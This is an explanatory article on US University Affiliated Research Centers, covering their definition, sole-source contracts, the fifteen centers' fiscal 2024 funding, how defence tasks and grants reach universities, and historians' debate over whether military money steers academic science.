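# University Affiliated Research Centers and defence influence on academic research in the United States

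## What a University Affiliated Research Center is

A University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) is a research organisation inside an American university that the Department of Defense pays to maintain a technical skill it considers essential. The Department gives these centers work without competition, through sole-source contracts. The largest of the fifteen centers, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, works on hypersonic flight, spacecraft and robotics, among other things. The one at the University of Alaska specialises in detecting nuclear explosions.

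The centers are only one way defence money reaches campuses. The Department also funds individual professors, usually through grants. People disagree about whether this money reaches basic science, limits publication, weakens a university's control over its own affairs, or changes what scientists study. Those arguments quickly go wrong when people treat a UARC as a very large grant, so the legal definition matters.

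### The definition

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), a document of eight pages. The Department there gives a UARC five defining traits:

1. It sits within a university or college.
2. It provides or maintains engineering, research or development capabilities that the Department regards as essential and defines as "core".
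3. It receives sole-source contracts under one particular paragraph of federal procurement law.
4. Those contracts bring in more than $6 million a year on average.
5. It has a long-term strategic relationship with the Department.

Federal agencies must normally award contracts competitively. Section 3204 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Use of procedures other than competitive procedures*, lists seven circumstances in which a defence agency may do otherwise. One applies when the agency needs a particular source "to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research, or development capability" at an educational institution, another nonprofit, or a federally funded research and development center. UARC contracts rest on this exception. A university laboratory funded under one of the other exceptions is not a UARC, even if it receives far more than $6 million a year without competition.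 In the Department's view, it is hiring such a laboratory for some other reason than to maintain a capability. A UARC may also win competitive awards or take money from other agencies, but that income falls outside the plan.

The $6 million is an average over the life of the contract, up to five years. Centers that existed before fiscal 2010 keep the older threshold of $2 million.

The Department wrote that the 2010 plan stays in force until something supersedes it, and no successor appears to be public. In 2022 James Dromazos, chief financial officer of Penn State's center, was still presenting the plan as the framework for a UARC contract to universities interested in hosting the newest center. His slides are in McBride and others (2022), *USAF HBCU UARC Industry Day* (HBCU stands for historically black colleges and universities). The plan refers to 10 U.S.C. 2304(c)(3)(B), which Congress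 renumbered as 3204(a)(3)(B) from 1 January 2022 without changing the wording of the exception. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *GTRI is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* still cites the old number, while the Army's acquisition rule on *Industrial mobilization; engineering, developmental, or research capability; or expert services* cites the new one.

Under U.S. Code section 3204, a contracting officer must justify in writing any award made without competition, including the reasons for using the exception and a finding that the cost will be fair and reasonable. More expensive contracts need higher-level approval, and above $75 million the agency's senior procurement executive must sign. The agency must then publish the justification, normally within 14 days of the award, except for any material exempt from disclosure.

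The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), written for officials who might want to use a center, explains that the Department permits sole-source awards as part of a long-term relationship, in return for the center maintaining essential skills and accepting limits on competing with industry. A center must also avoid conflicts of interest, because it has access to information that ordinary contractors do not, including companies' proprietary data. It may generally compete for science and technology work, but it generally may not bid against companies for development or production contracts that draw on expertise it built up with sole-source money. One military service or defence agency is the center's primary sponsor and reviews it about every five years, along with its core competencies, the fields of expertise that the Department has approved for it. Those fields also limit what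 sole-source work the center may take on.

Universities usually compete for a UARC, but only once, before it is established. Under the Department of Defense plan, a part of the Department that wants a new UARC must choose the university competitively, show that it has budgeted at least the threshold amount for the first five years, and avoid substantially duplicating an existing center. The Department can skip the competition in two cases. It can add a second center at a university that already has one if the first center's sponsor cannot fit the new work in. It can also designate a university with a long record of defence work in the field if no other university has maintained comparable capabilities with a similar record, a description that fits the older laboratories fairly well.

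### Budget categories, and two meanings of pure science

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget by how close the work is to something a soldier could use. The codes run from 6.1 to 6.8, as Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation*, sets them out for Congress. Four of them come up constantly in arguments about universities:

- **6.1, basic research**, seeks knowledge of fundamental phenomena with no specific product in mind.
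- **6.2, applied research**, is directed at a recognised military need and asks whether a proposed solution is feasible.
- **6.3, advanced technology development**, builds components and prototypes for experiments and field tests.
- **6.4, advanced component development and prototypes**, tries out integrated systems in realistic conditions.

In underwater acoustics, for example, a study of how sound scatters in seawater would be 6.1, and a study of whether that scattering could reveal a submarine would be 6.2. Building a trial sensor and testing it at sea would be 6.3, and testing a near-complete detection system under operating conditions would be 6.4.

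Officials call 6.1 to 6.3 together the science and technology budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 fund work that applies existing knowledge to current or near-term needs, and universities watch 6.1 most closely because they receive more than half of what the Department spends on it.

UARCs can do much more than basic research. In 2010 the Department wrote that they were not restricted to 6.1 and 6.2 and might also support 6.3 and 6.4 "when resources are available". Its 2013 guide described work across the whole range from 6.1 to 6.7, which ends with upgrades to weapons already in service. *Strategic Outreach* (Fuller, 2021), a set of slides by the official who then ran the Department's UARC program, gives the same range. The range does not show how the money is divided among the codes, which is harder to establish.

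The definition of basic research is also broader than the phrase suggests. The National Science Foundation's instructions to agencies for its annual funding survey (NSF, 2025) allow basic research to be done with broad applications in mind. For example, studying how plant genomes change counts as basic research, but optimising the genome of a specific crop does not. A 6.1 project can therefore be of great interest to the Navy and still be basic.

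In US policy, "fundamental research" is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so the term is not a synonym for "basic research". A 6.2 project on battery chemistry can be fundamental if the researchers are free to publish it, and a 6.1 project would lose that status if the sponsor restricted the results. In his 2022 industry-day slides, McBride, chief of staff of Georgia Tech's center, recommended the exclusion for fundamental research as a way to avoid sponsor approval of publications and limits on foreign staff. The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since late 2025, still uses the term in this sense when it screens university proposals for security risks, as in its *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026).

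### Two neighbours: FFRDCs and ordinary grants

UARCs are most similar to Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs). The Department of Defense sponsors ten FFRDCs, which it lists alongside the UARCs on its *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page. Five do studies and analysis, three of them at the RAND Corporation, and two do systems engineering. The other three are laboratories, two of them run by universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. A defence laboratory run by a university is therefore not necessarily a UARC, and MIT has both a UARC and an FFRDC.

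The same procurement exception covers UARCs and FFRDCs. *Defense Science and Technology* (2018) compares the two in a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A company or an independent nonprofit can operate an FFRDC, while a UARC has to belong to a university. An FFRDC may not answer an industry-style request for proposals, except to compete for running an FFRDC. Congress also sets a yearly ceiling on the staff time the Department may buy from FFRDCs, listed as 6,053 staff-years on the Department's current page. Officials at the Software Engineering Institute told GAO that they decline many requests because of the ceiling. GAO lists no such ceiling for UARCs, so their size depends on what sponsors order and what their universities will accept.

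This difference also affects the statistics. Under the NSF survey's instructions, agencies report UARC money as higher education funding and FFRDC money in a separate category. A federal table of defence research at universities will therefore include the Johns Hopkins laboratory but not Lincoln Laboratory. The foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also cautions, in *Notes associated with agencies included in the Survey of Federal Funds*, that when the Department of Defense funds development at a university, the work typically happens in an affiliated nonacademic laboratory, separate from the departments where professors do research. Dividing total defence money by the number of universities or professors therefore gives a misleading picture of campus life.

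A grant to a professor is legally a form of support for a purpose. The agency buys nothing for itself and does not expect to be much involved. Under a contract, the agency specifies what it wants delivered and gains rights to the results. Professors commonly respond to a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call in which a defence agency describes research it would like to see, or enter a regular competition. In one annual Department of Defense program, university investigators submit specific proposals and the research offices of the military services make the awards.

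Erin Fitzgerald-Rey of the University of Maryland's center told universities at the 2022 industry day that UARC proposals are developed in coordination with the government and start from its needs, "not ground-up". Most projects last 12 to 18 months and have milestones and deliverables, and many restrict the participation of foreign citizens. In exchange, the projects tend to be larger, and researchers can work with operational organisations they could not otherwise reach. The Maryland center does sensitive work for intelligence agencies, so the restrictions are probably a bigger constraint there than at, for example, MIT's nanotechnology institute.

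### From wartime laboratories to Howard University

The oldest centers predate the label by half a century. Johns Hopkins set up the Applied Physics Laboratory in 1942, the University of Washington followed with its own in 1943, and Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin founded their laboratories in 1945. All four grew out of research programs of the Second World War era, and the Navy is still their primary sponsor.

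For decades UARCs were simply university laboratories with long-standing military customers. By the early 1990s Congress had restricted defence awards made to universities without competition and imposed reporting requirements on them. At its request, GAO checked a year's contracts and grants for compliance in *Defense Research and Development* (1994). Fuller dates the formal category to 1996, when the Director for Defense Research and Engineering issued a policy, and stresses that UARCs have no statutory origin. Congress wrote the contracting exception, but the Department of Defense created the category and can change it. Georgia Tech says that its institute became a UARC in 1995, and McBride's slides call it a founding center from that year. The most likely explanation is that individual designations came slightly before the general policy.

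The "founded" column in the Department's list mixes opening dates with designation dates. It gives 1942 for Johns Hopkins, when the laboratory opened, but 1995 for Georgia Tech, when the laboratory received its designation. The list gives 2008 for the University of Hawaii's laboratory, while Fuller's slides give 2004.

After 1996 the Department began to create new centers as well as recognise existing ones. The Army led with three single-field institutes: creative technologies for training at the University of Southern California in 1999, nanotechnology at MIT in 2002, and biotechnology at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2003. A systems engineering center followed at Stevens Institute of Technology in 2008, run as a consortium so that researchers at other universities can work through it. The University of Nebraska gained a center in 2012 and the University of Alaska in 2018.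 The University of Maryland's center began in 2003 as a language-research center for the National Security Agency and took its present form in 2017. The most recent is Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, which studies machines that can act with some independence in combat. The Air Force has sponsored it since 2023.

### The fifteen centers and their money

The sponsors below come from the Department's list. The fields are shortened from Fuller's slides, except for Howard's, since Howard joined later. The funding figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*, part of its annual report *Federal Funds for Research and Development* (2026). An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, now or later, so these figures are not what the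 centers spent in the year.

| Center | Primary sponsor | Field | From Defense, fiscal 2024 ($ million) | From all federal agencies ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | Hypersonics, cybersecurity, spacecraft, AI, robotics | 833.6 | 1,294.0 |
| Utah State, Space Dynamics Laboratory | Missile Defense Agency | Sensing and tracking in space | 208.9 | 213.5 |
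| Penn State, Applied Research Laboratory | Navy | Undersea technology | 111.5 | 129.2 |
| Southern California, Institute for Creative Technologies | Army | Training methods | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Texas at Austin, Applied Research Laboratories | Navy | Undersea detection | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | Army | Electronic warfare, missiles and missile defence | 75.6 | 110.7 |
| Maryland, Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security | Under Secretary for intelligence | Behavioural science, human-machine systems | 57.7 | 58.3 |
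| Nebraska, National Strategic Research Institute | Strategic Command | Countering weapons of mass destruction | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Howard, Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy | Air Force | Autonomous systems | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| MIT, Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies | Army | Nanotechnology and materials | 24.0 | 72.1 |
| Stevens, Systems Engineering Research Center | Under Secretary for research and engineering | Systems engineering for procurement | 8.4 | 19.8 |
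| Hawaii, Applied Research Laboratory | Navy | Sensors, ocean environment, renewable energy | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Washington, Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | Ocean environment and sensing | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Alaska, Geophysical Detection of Nuclear Proliferation | Pentagon threat-reduction office | Detecting nuclear explosions | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Santa Barbara, Institute for Collaborative Biotechnologies | Army | Biology and its uses | 0.4 | 15.9 |
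| **All fifteen** | | | **1,579.5** | **2,180.7** |

The Department of Defense provided $1.58 billion of the $2.18 billion. Johns Hopkins received 53% of the Department's funding, and Johns Hopkins and Utah State together received 66%. Half the centers received less than $42 million from the Department. NASA provided $428 million, most of the remaining money, and nearly all of it went to Johns Hopkins. The average is therefore a poor guide to any individual UARC, because the category includes both a billion-dollar engineering laboratory and institutes the size of a university department.

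A UARC's primary sponsor is not always its largest funder. In McBride's breakdown, Georgia Tech receives 26% of its funding from the Air Force and 22% from the Army, its primary sponsor.

The small entries need more care. Santa Barbara shows $0.44 million from Defense and $14.9 million from the Department of Energy, which is odd for an Army biotechnology institute. MIT's soldier institute appears to receive twice as much from Energy as from Defense, and more than half of the Stevens total is National Science Foundation money. A plausible explanation is that some agencies reported awards to the whole university under the name of its center. The reverse mistake, recording a center's defence money under its university, would help explain why Washington's eighty-year-old laboratory shows only $5.5 million. In its description of the survey, *Survey of Federal Funds for Research and Development*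 (2026), the statistics office acknowledges that some agencies do not track their money to the organisation that does the work, and that it has not determined how large the resulting errors are.

The survey also leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, so any money those agencies pay the centers is missing. It does not count work in categories 6.7 and 6.8 as research and development, although UARCs may do 6.7 work. It has collected separate data on UARCs only since the fiscal 2021–22 edition, so it cannot show a long-term trend. Commitments can also be uneven from year to year. Alaska and Santa Barbara both fall below the minimum for a UARC on these figures, but the minimum is a multi-year average, so one low year does not show that either has ceased to qualify.

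Other published figures do not settle the matter. GAO put average Defense funding at $27 million per UARC in fiscal 2017, or about $350 million in total for thirteen centers. That is less than half of what the survey shows for Johns Hopkins alone seven years later. Growth can hardly explain the difference, and GAO most likely counted a narrower category of funding. When the University of Central Florida joined the Stevens consortium, it announced that membership gave access to an allotment of about $105 million a year over five years, while the survey shows $8.4 million from Defense. The larger number may be a contract ceiling, which nobody is obliged to spend.

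Even if the survey missed $100 million of defence money across Washington, Santa Barbara and the other small centers, Johns Hopkins would still have half of the Department's total, so the funding would remain concentrated at the top. Comparisons among the smaller centers are less reliable, and a claim that rests on Santa Barbara's $0.44 million is not convincing until the university's own accounts confirm the figure.

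## How a defence need becomes a university research project

A military office with a technical problem can send it to a UARC as a paid task, or a defence agency can publish a call for proposals from professors. The UARC route involves more officials, and fewer people outside the Pentagon know how it works.

### From an approved field to a task order

Suppose a Navy office that buys torpedoes wants Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory to develop a quieter propeller. The request suits the laboratory because undersea technology is one of its core competencies.

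The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering will have approved that competency long before, and must also approve any change to it. One center's competencies may not duplicate another's unless the Under Secretary specifically allows it, according to Fuller's slides for a National Academies meeting, *NASEM Town Hall* (2022). Only the Under Secretary can establish, transfer or close a center, and he or she rarely agrees to a new one. Between 2004 and August 2022 the Department designated only three, despite numerous requests from military offices and academics, according to a talk Fuller gave to universities, reproduced in Coleman's *Industry Day University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022). The primary sponsor drafts the list of competencies together with the center, so a university can argue for a new field but cannot add one by itself.

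The torpedo office is what the Department calls a tasking activity, the part that needs the work and pays for it. Under the Department of Defense's (2010) management plan, the office must define a task within the approved competencies, explain why the center is the "performer of choice", and identify the budget category of the money. It can also hire a company instead. This is probably the most important choice in the chain, because UARC status brings no money of its own and a center has to find customers. Fuller's slides list "No set-aside funding" among the little-known facts about the centers, meaning that each order comes out of the regular budget of the office that places it.

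A contracting activity then writes the order. For Penn State this is the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys the Navy's ships and undersea weapons. Its staff must check that the task fits the center's mission and competencies, and can refuse one that does not. But neither the contracting activity nor the primary sponsor may turn away work from elsewhere in the Department of Defense "without sufficient cause". The plan does not define sufficient cause. A poor fit with the competencies would presumably count, and so might a task that crowded out the sponsor's own work, since every center must have a way to prevent that. The Department says on its current web page that the sponsor approves all the work a center carries out. Under the two documents together, the sponsor can review every task but cannot reserve the center for its own work.

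The center helps decide what work it does. The plan requires it to define and rank tasks with its sponsor and customers, so its engineers can influence what the torpedo office asks for, and they can approach an office with an idea. The plan has no procedure for declining a task. In practice, a center proposes how it would do the work before it gets an order, so it can presumably decline by not making a proposal. The university can also set its own limits, because the Department expressly left the authority of university boards intact.

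About every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal, the primary sponsor reviews whether the center's competencies are still relevant, whether its past tasks fell within them, and whether it has conflicts of interest. The sponsor's report must reach the Pentagon's research office 60 days before the new contract. In slides included in McBride's *Industry Day* (2022), James Dromazos of Penn State describes the Navy's process. The laboratory gives the Navy a list of contacts at the offices that fund it, and the Navy surveys the largest of them before deciding whether to reaffirm the competencies. The survey is a good way to learn whether these offices are satisfied, but it gives little evidence of whether another university could do the work better, because it does not include other universities.

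In 1994 Congress ordered the Department to set yearly limits on money and staff for the major centers, and to evaluate whether to open their future contracts to competition. The Department says the 2010 plan implements that law. However, the plan allows the research office to impose limits "if appropriate" without requiring it to do so, and has no procedure for putting an existing center's contract out to competition.

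### What a center gives up

If the Navy asked Penn State to compare propellers from two manufacturers, the laboratory's engineers would see both companies' drawings and test results. Neither company would want to share that information if the laboratory could then bid to build the winning propeller. This is the main reason UARCs are generally barred from bidding against industry for development or production work. The bar also protects companies from a rival whose skills the government has paid to maintain.

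The primary sponsor's contract sets the exact limits, and the center's other defence contracts must be consistent with it. Only the Pentagon's research office can grant a waiver. A center that offers its capabilities to one company must offer them equally to all potential industrial partners.

Dromazos's slides include the flowchart that Penn State uses to apply these rules. The laboratory may answer a Broad Agency Announcement, and it may accept work directly from a Navy program through its UARC contract. It must refuse a subcontract from a defence company if the arrangement creates a real or apparent conflict with its Navy work, but if a Navy program office asks for the arrangement, the laboratory can seek approval and a waiver.

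Under the conflict-of-interest clause that Dromazos reproduces, a laboratory that discovers a conflict must disclose it immediately and in full, and the government may still end the contract. If the laboratory knew or should have known of the conflict and did not disclose it, the government may terminate for default, which does much more damage to a contractor's reputation. The contracting officer's decision on whether a conflict exists is final.

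### Howard University's center, from need to contract

The newest center shows the whole process, including the competition that most of the older ones never went through. In June 2022 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall announced plans for a center on tactical autonomy, the Air Force's term for systems that carry out short-term actions with authority that humans have delegated and limited. An example would be a drone that finds its own way around a radar site on a mission set by a commander. Kendall pointed to China's military modernisation and said the existing centers left a gap in this field, according to the Department of Defense's *Air Force, DOD Plan New University Affiliated Research Center* (2022). The gap must have been fairly narrow, since Johns Hopkins already had AI and robotics among its competencies and Maryland's center advertised work on autonomy.

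The Air Force also wanted to help historically Black universities compete for federal research money, as Congress had told the Department to do, so it limited the lead role to those universities. A candidate also needed a rating of at least R2, or "high research activity", in the Carnegie Classification, the standard ranking of American universities by research output. Eleven qualified. None had the top rating, R1, and the Air Force wanted at least one to reach it. Howard did so in 2025, but the criteria had been simplified by then, so it is hard to tell how much the center contributed.

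The Air Force issued its call, a Broad Agency Announcement, in September 2022. HigherGov's *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU led Tactical Autonomy* (2022), a copy on a commercial site that republishes procurement records, names three obstacles to using autonomous systems:

- **Trust.** Machine learning is unpredictable, and commanders need assurance that a system will behave correctly.
- **Collaboration between platforms.** Different autonomous systems have to work together in changing conditions.
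- **Human-machine teaming.** Systems that still need close supervision create new problems for their operators.

Officials wrote this list before any university applied, and all three items are still the center's focus areas. Four universities applied by the November deadline. In January 2023 the Department announced that Howard had won.

Howard leads a consortium of eight other historically Black institutions: Jackson State, Tuskegee, Hampton, Bowie State, Norfolk State, Delaware State, Florida Memorial and Tougaloo. Under its five-year contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force can place individual orders worth up to $90 million in total. The first order, worth about $3 million when awarded, covered management costs before any research began, paying for staffing, finance, information technology and regular communication with the Air Force.

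In Castrejon (2023), *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center*, Seana McNeal, the center's deputy program manager at the Air Force, described how research projects start. Two technical leaders at the Air Force laboratory asked colleagues for topics. The laboratory passed these to Howard, which showed them to the consortium. Members chose topics and wrote proposals, so they could decline any topic and decide how to approach the ones they liked. The laboratory's technical staff then selected which proposals to fund. Other agencies could also suggest topics, but most came from the laboratory.

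By 2025 the center had more than 25 projects under way. The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy's *Capabilities brief* (2025) lists the products the center wants to deliver, including AI models that users can update, real-time estimates of how far to trust a system, and tools for cyber defence and logistics. The center also uses the brief to invite other defence offices to place work in four stages: a planning meeting, an outline plan, a short white paper for review, and a formal request for a proposal. Like any center without a guaranteed budget, it has to sell its services.

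It is hard to establish how much money Howard's center gets. The Air Force committed $12 million a year, and two Pentagon offices promised $2 million each. *Building the UARC*, in Howard's magazine The Dig, gives $18 million a year, which is just the $90 million maximum divided by five. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics shows $27.6 million from the Department in fiscal 2024 alone. But HigherGov's contract record, *FA955023D0001*, shows only $13.6 million committed by early 2026, three years after the award, out of $27.4 million in orders. The management order can run to $14.2 million over five years, about half the value of all the orders, according to HigherGov's *FA955023D0001-FA955023F0002*.

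The survey figure may include awards to the wider university, as with some of the other small centers. If the contract record is complete, the center has received about $4.4 million a year through the contract, less than the $6 million average that a UARC is supposed to reach. The work also differs from what the Air Force planned. Officials told applicants to expect mostly applied research and possibly some basic research, but 83% of the Department's money in fiscal 2024 went to development, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers, by type of R&D*.

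The contract's ordering period ends in January 2028, and the Air Force must recertify the center to continue.

### The grant route

A professor looking for a defence grant typically starts with a Broad Agency Announcement from one of the research offices of the Army, Navy or Air Force. The offices keep some of these calls open for long periods and describe their interests broadly. The Air Force's basic research account, for instance, covers machine learning, cybersecurity, autonomous decision-making and the study of biological systems, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*. The professor picks a problem within such a field and usually discusses it with the program officer in charge before writing a full proposal. Because the call sets no common task, reviewers can judge each proposal on its own merits, but the program officer can still turn down excellent science that does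 not fit the office's interests or budget.

Air Force officials also used a Broad Agency Announcement to choose Howard. The university was competing for a position that would let it receive projects without further open competition, whereas a professor who answers an ordinary call competes for a project.

Defence programs differ in how much freedom they give professors. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative funds teams, often from several universities, to work on problems that no single discipline can handle. Program officers publish a list of fairly specific topics, and teams compete for awards, which typically last three years with an option for two more. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force requested $94.1 million for university research of this general kind, according to HigherGov's *University Research Initiatives*.

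The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship gives a single professor up to $3 million over five years for ambitious basic research. The Department names broad fields and the professor chooses the question, so researchers have more freedom than in the other programs described here.

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a program manager, who normally serves for a few years, sets a difficult technical goal, wins approval for a program to reach it, and publishes a call for proposals. Universities and companies, often in mixed teams, compete by proposing methods. The work proceeds in phases with measurable targets, and the manager can drop a team that misses them. DARPA often funds universities through contracts or cooperative agreements, in which the agency stays closely involved, so a "DARPA grant" may not legally be a grant.

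Ordinary grants are much smaller than a center's funding. In fiscal 2024 the Department of Defense awarded $50.1 million to 98 researchers at historically Black and other minority-serving institutions, an average of about $511,000 each. Research grants in the previous year's competition were at most $800,000 over four years, which might support a professor's summer salary and a couple of doctoral students. The Air Force planned to spend $60 million over five years on Howard's center alone.

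The 6.1 account that pays for most of this work is also shrinking. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $2.68 billion in fiscal 2025, $2.40 billion in 2026 and a request for $2.14 billion in 2027.

### The two routes compared

DARPA has a column of its own below because it combines features of both routes.

| | UARC task order | Research office grant | DARPA program |
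|---|---|---|---|
| **Who names the topic** | The defence office that pays, within approved competencies and often after discussion with the center | The professor, within fields the agency lists; program officers name it for many team awards | The program manager |
| **Who competes** | Usually universities, once, for the center itself; nobody for most later orders | Professors and university teams, for each award | Universities and companies, for each program |
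| **How long the money lasts** | Often 12 to 18 months per project, under a renewable contract of about five years | Commonly three to five years | Several years, in phases that a team must pass |
| **What the Department receives** | Specified deliverables: tests, prototypes, software, advice | Reports, publications, trained students | Results against set targets, often including a demonstration |

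Individual center projects tend to be shorter than grants, but a center's relationship with its military sponsor can last for decades. Penn State's laboratory has worked for the Navy since 1945, while a professor's link with a research office may end with a single award.

Military needs also influence the choice of topic under the grant route. Program officers decide which fields to list and which proposals to fund, and DARPA's goals can be narrower than a center's competencies. The clearest difference is that refusing work is riskier for a center. A tenured professor who ignores a call keeps a salary and can look for money elsewhere, but a center depends on orders to pay its full-time research staff, so turning down a task can put jobs at risk.

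## Four positions on what defence money does to universities

Military needs influence what professors and laboratories study, whether the money comes as a grant or a task order. People who know the system well draw four different conclusions. Several historians think defence money steers science. Others, along with the universities' lobbying groups, think it enlarges science and leaves researchers largely free. Pentagon officials and some universities argue that separate laboratories keep restricted work away from the campus. A fourth group thinks the Department of Defense gets too little for its money or guards the results too loosely.

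Some of these views are compatible. Someone could believe that the Navy greatly advanced oceanography in the 1950s and that it gets poor value from universities today. The first two views conflict, but often because the people who hold them compare the present with different imagined pasts.

### What counts as steering

Defence money steers a field if it makes the field's topics, methods or people different from what they would have been without it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 study sonar. The Navy then pays for 50 new posts, 40 of them in sonar. Sonar's share rises from 20% to 40%, and the other topics grow from 80 people to 90. If the Navy instead creates no posts but offers generous funding for sonar, and 20 of the existing researchers switch to it, sonar's share is again 40%, but the other topics shrink from 80 people to 60.

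The first case is enlargement and the second is displacement. Sonar's share of the field is the same in both, but the effects on a biologist who studies whales are very different. The two are harder to separate in practice, because some of the people who fill the new posts would otherwise have gone into other topics as students.

The comparison also depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. If a civilian agency had paid for the same 50 posts and divided them in the same proportions as the field's existing posts, 10 would have gone to sonar and 40 to everything else.

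| | Sonar | Other topics | Sonar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Navy pays for 50 posts, 40 in sonar | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 20 existing researchers switch to sonar | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Civilian agency pays for 50 posts, spread as before | 30 | 120 | 20% |

Compared with the last row, the other topics have 30 fewer people when the Navy funds 50 posts, although nobody left those topics. So the comparison depends heavily on whether Congress would ever have given the Navy's money to a civilian agency, and counting researchers cannot establish that.

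### Defence money steers science

The best-known holders of this view are three historians of science: Paul Forman, who studied American physics, Stuart Leslie, who studied MIT and Stanford, and Naomi Oreskes, who studied oceanography. Their arguments differ in detail but share four steps:

1. For long periods the military was the dominant patron of important fields. In 1949, for example, defence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of the money for basic physics research at American universities, a finding of Forman's that Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, discusses in an MIT lecture.
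2. A patron with a mission pays mainly for work that serves the mission.
3. Researchers who depend on one patron adapt to it, sometimes without noticing.
4. The effects outlast the grants, because the field keeps the instruments, the habits and the people that the money produced.

Defence money can influence research without an officer telling a scientist what to conclude. In a 1993 book quoted at length in *Science policy and the Cold War*, Leslie argues that military technologies defined the critical problems for a generation, and that those problems determined what engineers studied, what they built and where they found jobs. Leslie also argues that the needs of the national security state set the pattern for engineering education at MIT, so the influence reached students who never worked on a military contract.

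Oreskes (2020) asks the same question about the Navy's influence on ocean science in *Science on a Mission*. In a review of the book, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge sort that influence into six kinds: the Navy affected which questions scientists pursued, how they pictured the ocean, who could see the data, which instruments engineers built, which policies scientists argued for, and how scientists later described their motives.

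The last kind matters most to the argument. Oreskes argues that oceanographers "painted their projects white", describing work with military purposes as pure science after the fact. The common story is the opposite, that they pretended pure research was useful to the Navy so that the Navy would pay for it. If Oreskes is right, a professor's sincere report of having been free is weak evidence, and the opposing side relies on such reports a good deal.

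*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) applies the argument to artificial intelligence and adds a moral premise. It argues that the label "basic research" lets professors avoid asking what their work is for, even though calls for proposals under that label reward military relevance. It also argues that the influence runs both ways, since agencies take up whatever methods computer scientists are excited about. This makes the account more realistic but weakens the claim that defence money steers research, because an agency that follows academic fashion is paying partly for research that would have happened anyway.

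The steering argument is weakest in its choice of baseline. Forman wrote of the "distorting" effects of military money, and according to an essay in Berfrois, historians still dispute the word. Calling research distorted implies that it would otherwise have taken some other course. *Science policy and the Cold War* suggests one, the research that a more traditional university would have chosen, and raises the question of whether some of the billions might have gone to famine or disease instead. But large federal budgets for academic physics were themselves new after 1945. The traditional university would have chosen its own topics with far less money to pursue them, so it is a different baseline from a civilian government program on the same scale. Proponents of the steering argument often fail to specify which they mean.

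### Defence money enlarges science and leaves researchers free

In *Cold war and hot physics*, the historian Daniel Kevles accepts the first step of the steering argument, describing defence agencies as the principal patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. Yet in his account physics "flourished" under them. Particle physics grew along with branches that had direct military uses, such as microelectronics, and the discipline as a whole became more diverse.

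The enlargement position holds that Congress votes more readily for defence than for curiosity-driven research, so ocean science would not otherwise have received most of the money the Navy spends on it. On this view, the case in the last row of the table above never occurs. The history of physics offers some support, since Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950 and the defence agencies' share of academic physics funding was even higher four years later. However, a supporter of the steering position could reply that Congress kept the civilian agency small because the military was already paying for research.

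Nobody can know in advance which basic research will matter to the armed forces, so a sensible military patron funds widely and lets good people choose their questions. Academic freedom is then part of what the Department pays for. Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology and a former Purdue professor, argued along these lines in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. He did not want to cut off research paths too early, because research often has "serendipitous, unexpected outcomes", and named the internet, lasers and hypersonic flight as examples. Hypersonic flight fits the argument poorly, because by Jewell's own account the knowledge came from the Apollo program, so the military benefited from a civilian agency's spending.

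The terms of some awards, most clearly the Vannevar Bush fellowship, support the claim that researchers keep their freedom. According to Physics Today, half of the Office of Naval Research's research money in the 1950s went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities.

Universities make a more practical version of the case when they lobby. The Science Coalition (2025), a group of research universities, credits federal spending on university science with GPS, advanced radar, quantum computing and AI. The claim covers money from several agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, so it shows little about defence funding in particular. The Coalition for National Security Research (CNSR 2025), which campaigns for the Pentagon's science budget, urged Congress in an October 2025 letter about the annual defence bill to preserve "fundamental scientific exploration"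 alongside research tied to military missions.

The letter also objected to two conditions in the House version of the bill. One would have barred funds for gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new abilities. The coalition feared that the definition was broad enough to stop work on emerging diseases and medical countermeasures. The other would have barred funds for universities that allow antisemitic demonstrations, and the coalition thought its definitions were too vague to apply. People who think defence money leaves researchers free often have in mind the program officers they deal with. They may be right about those officers, but both of these restrictions came from Congress.

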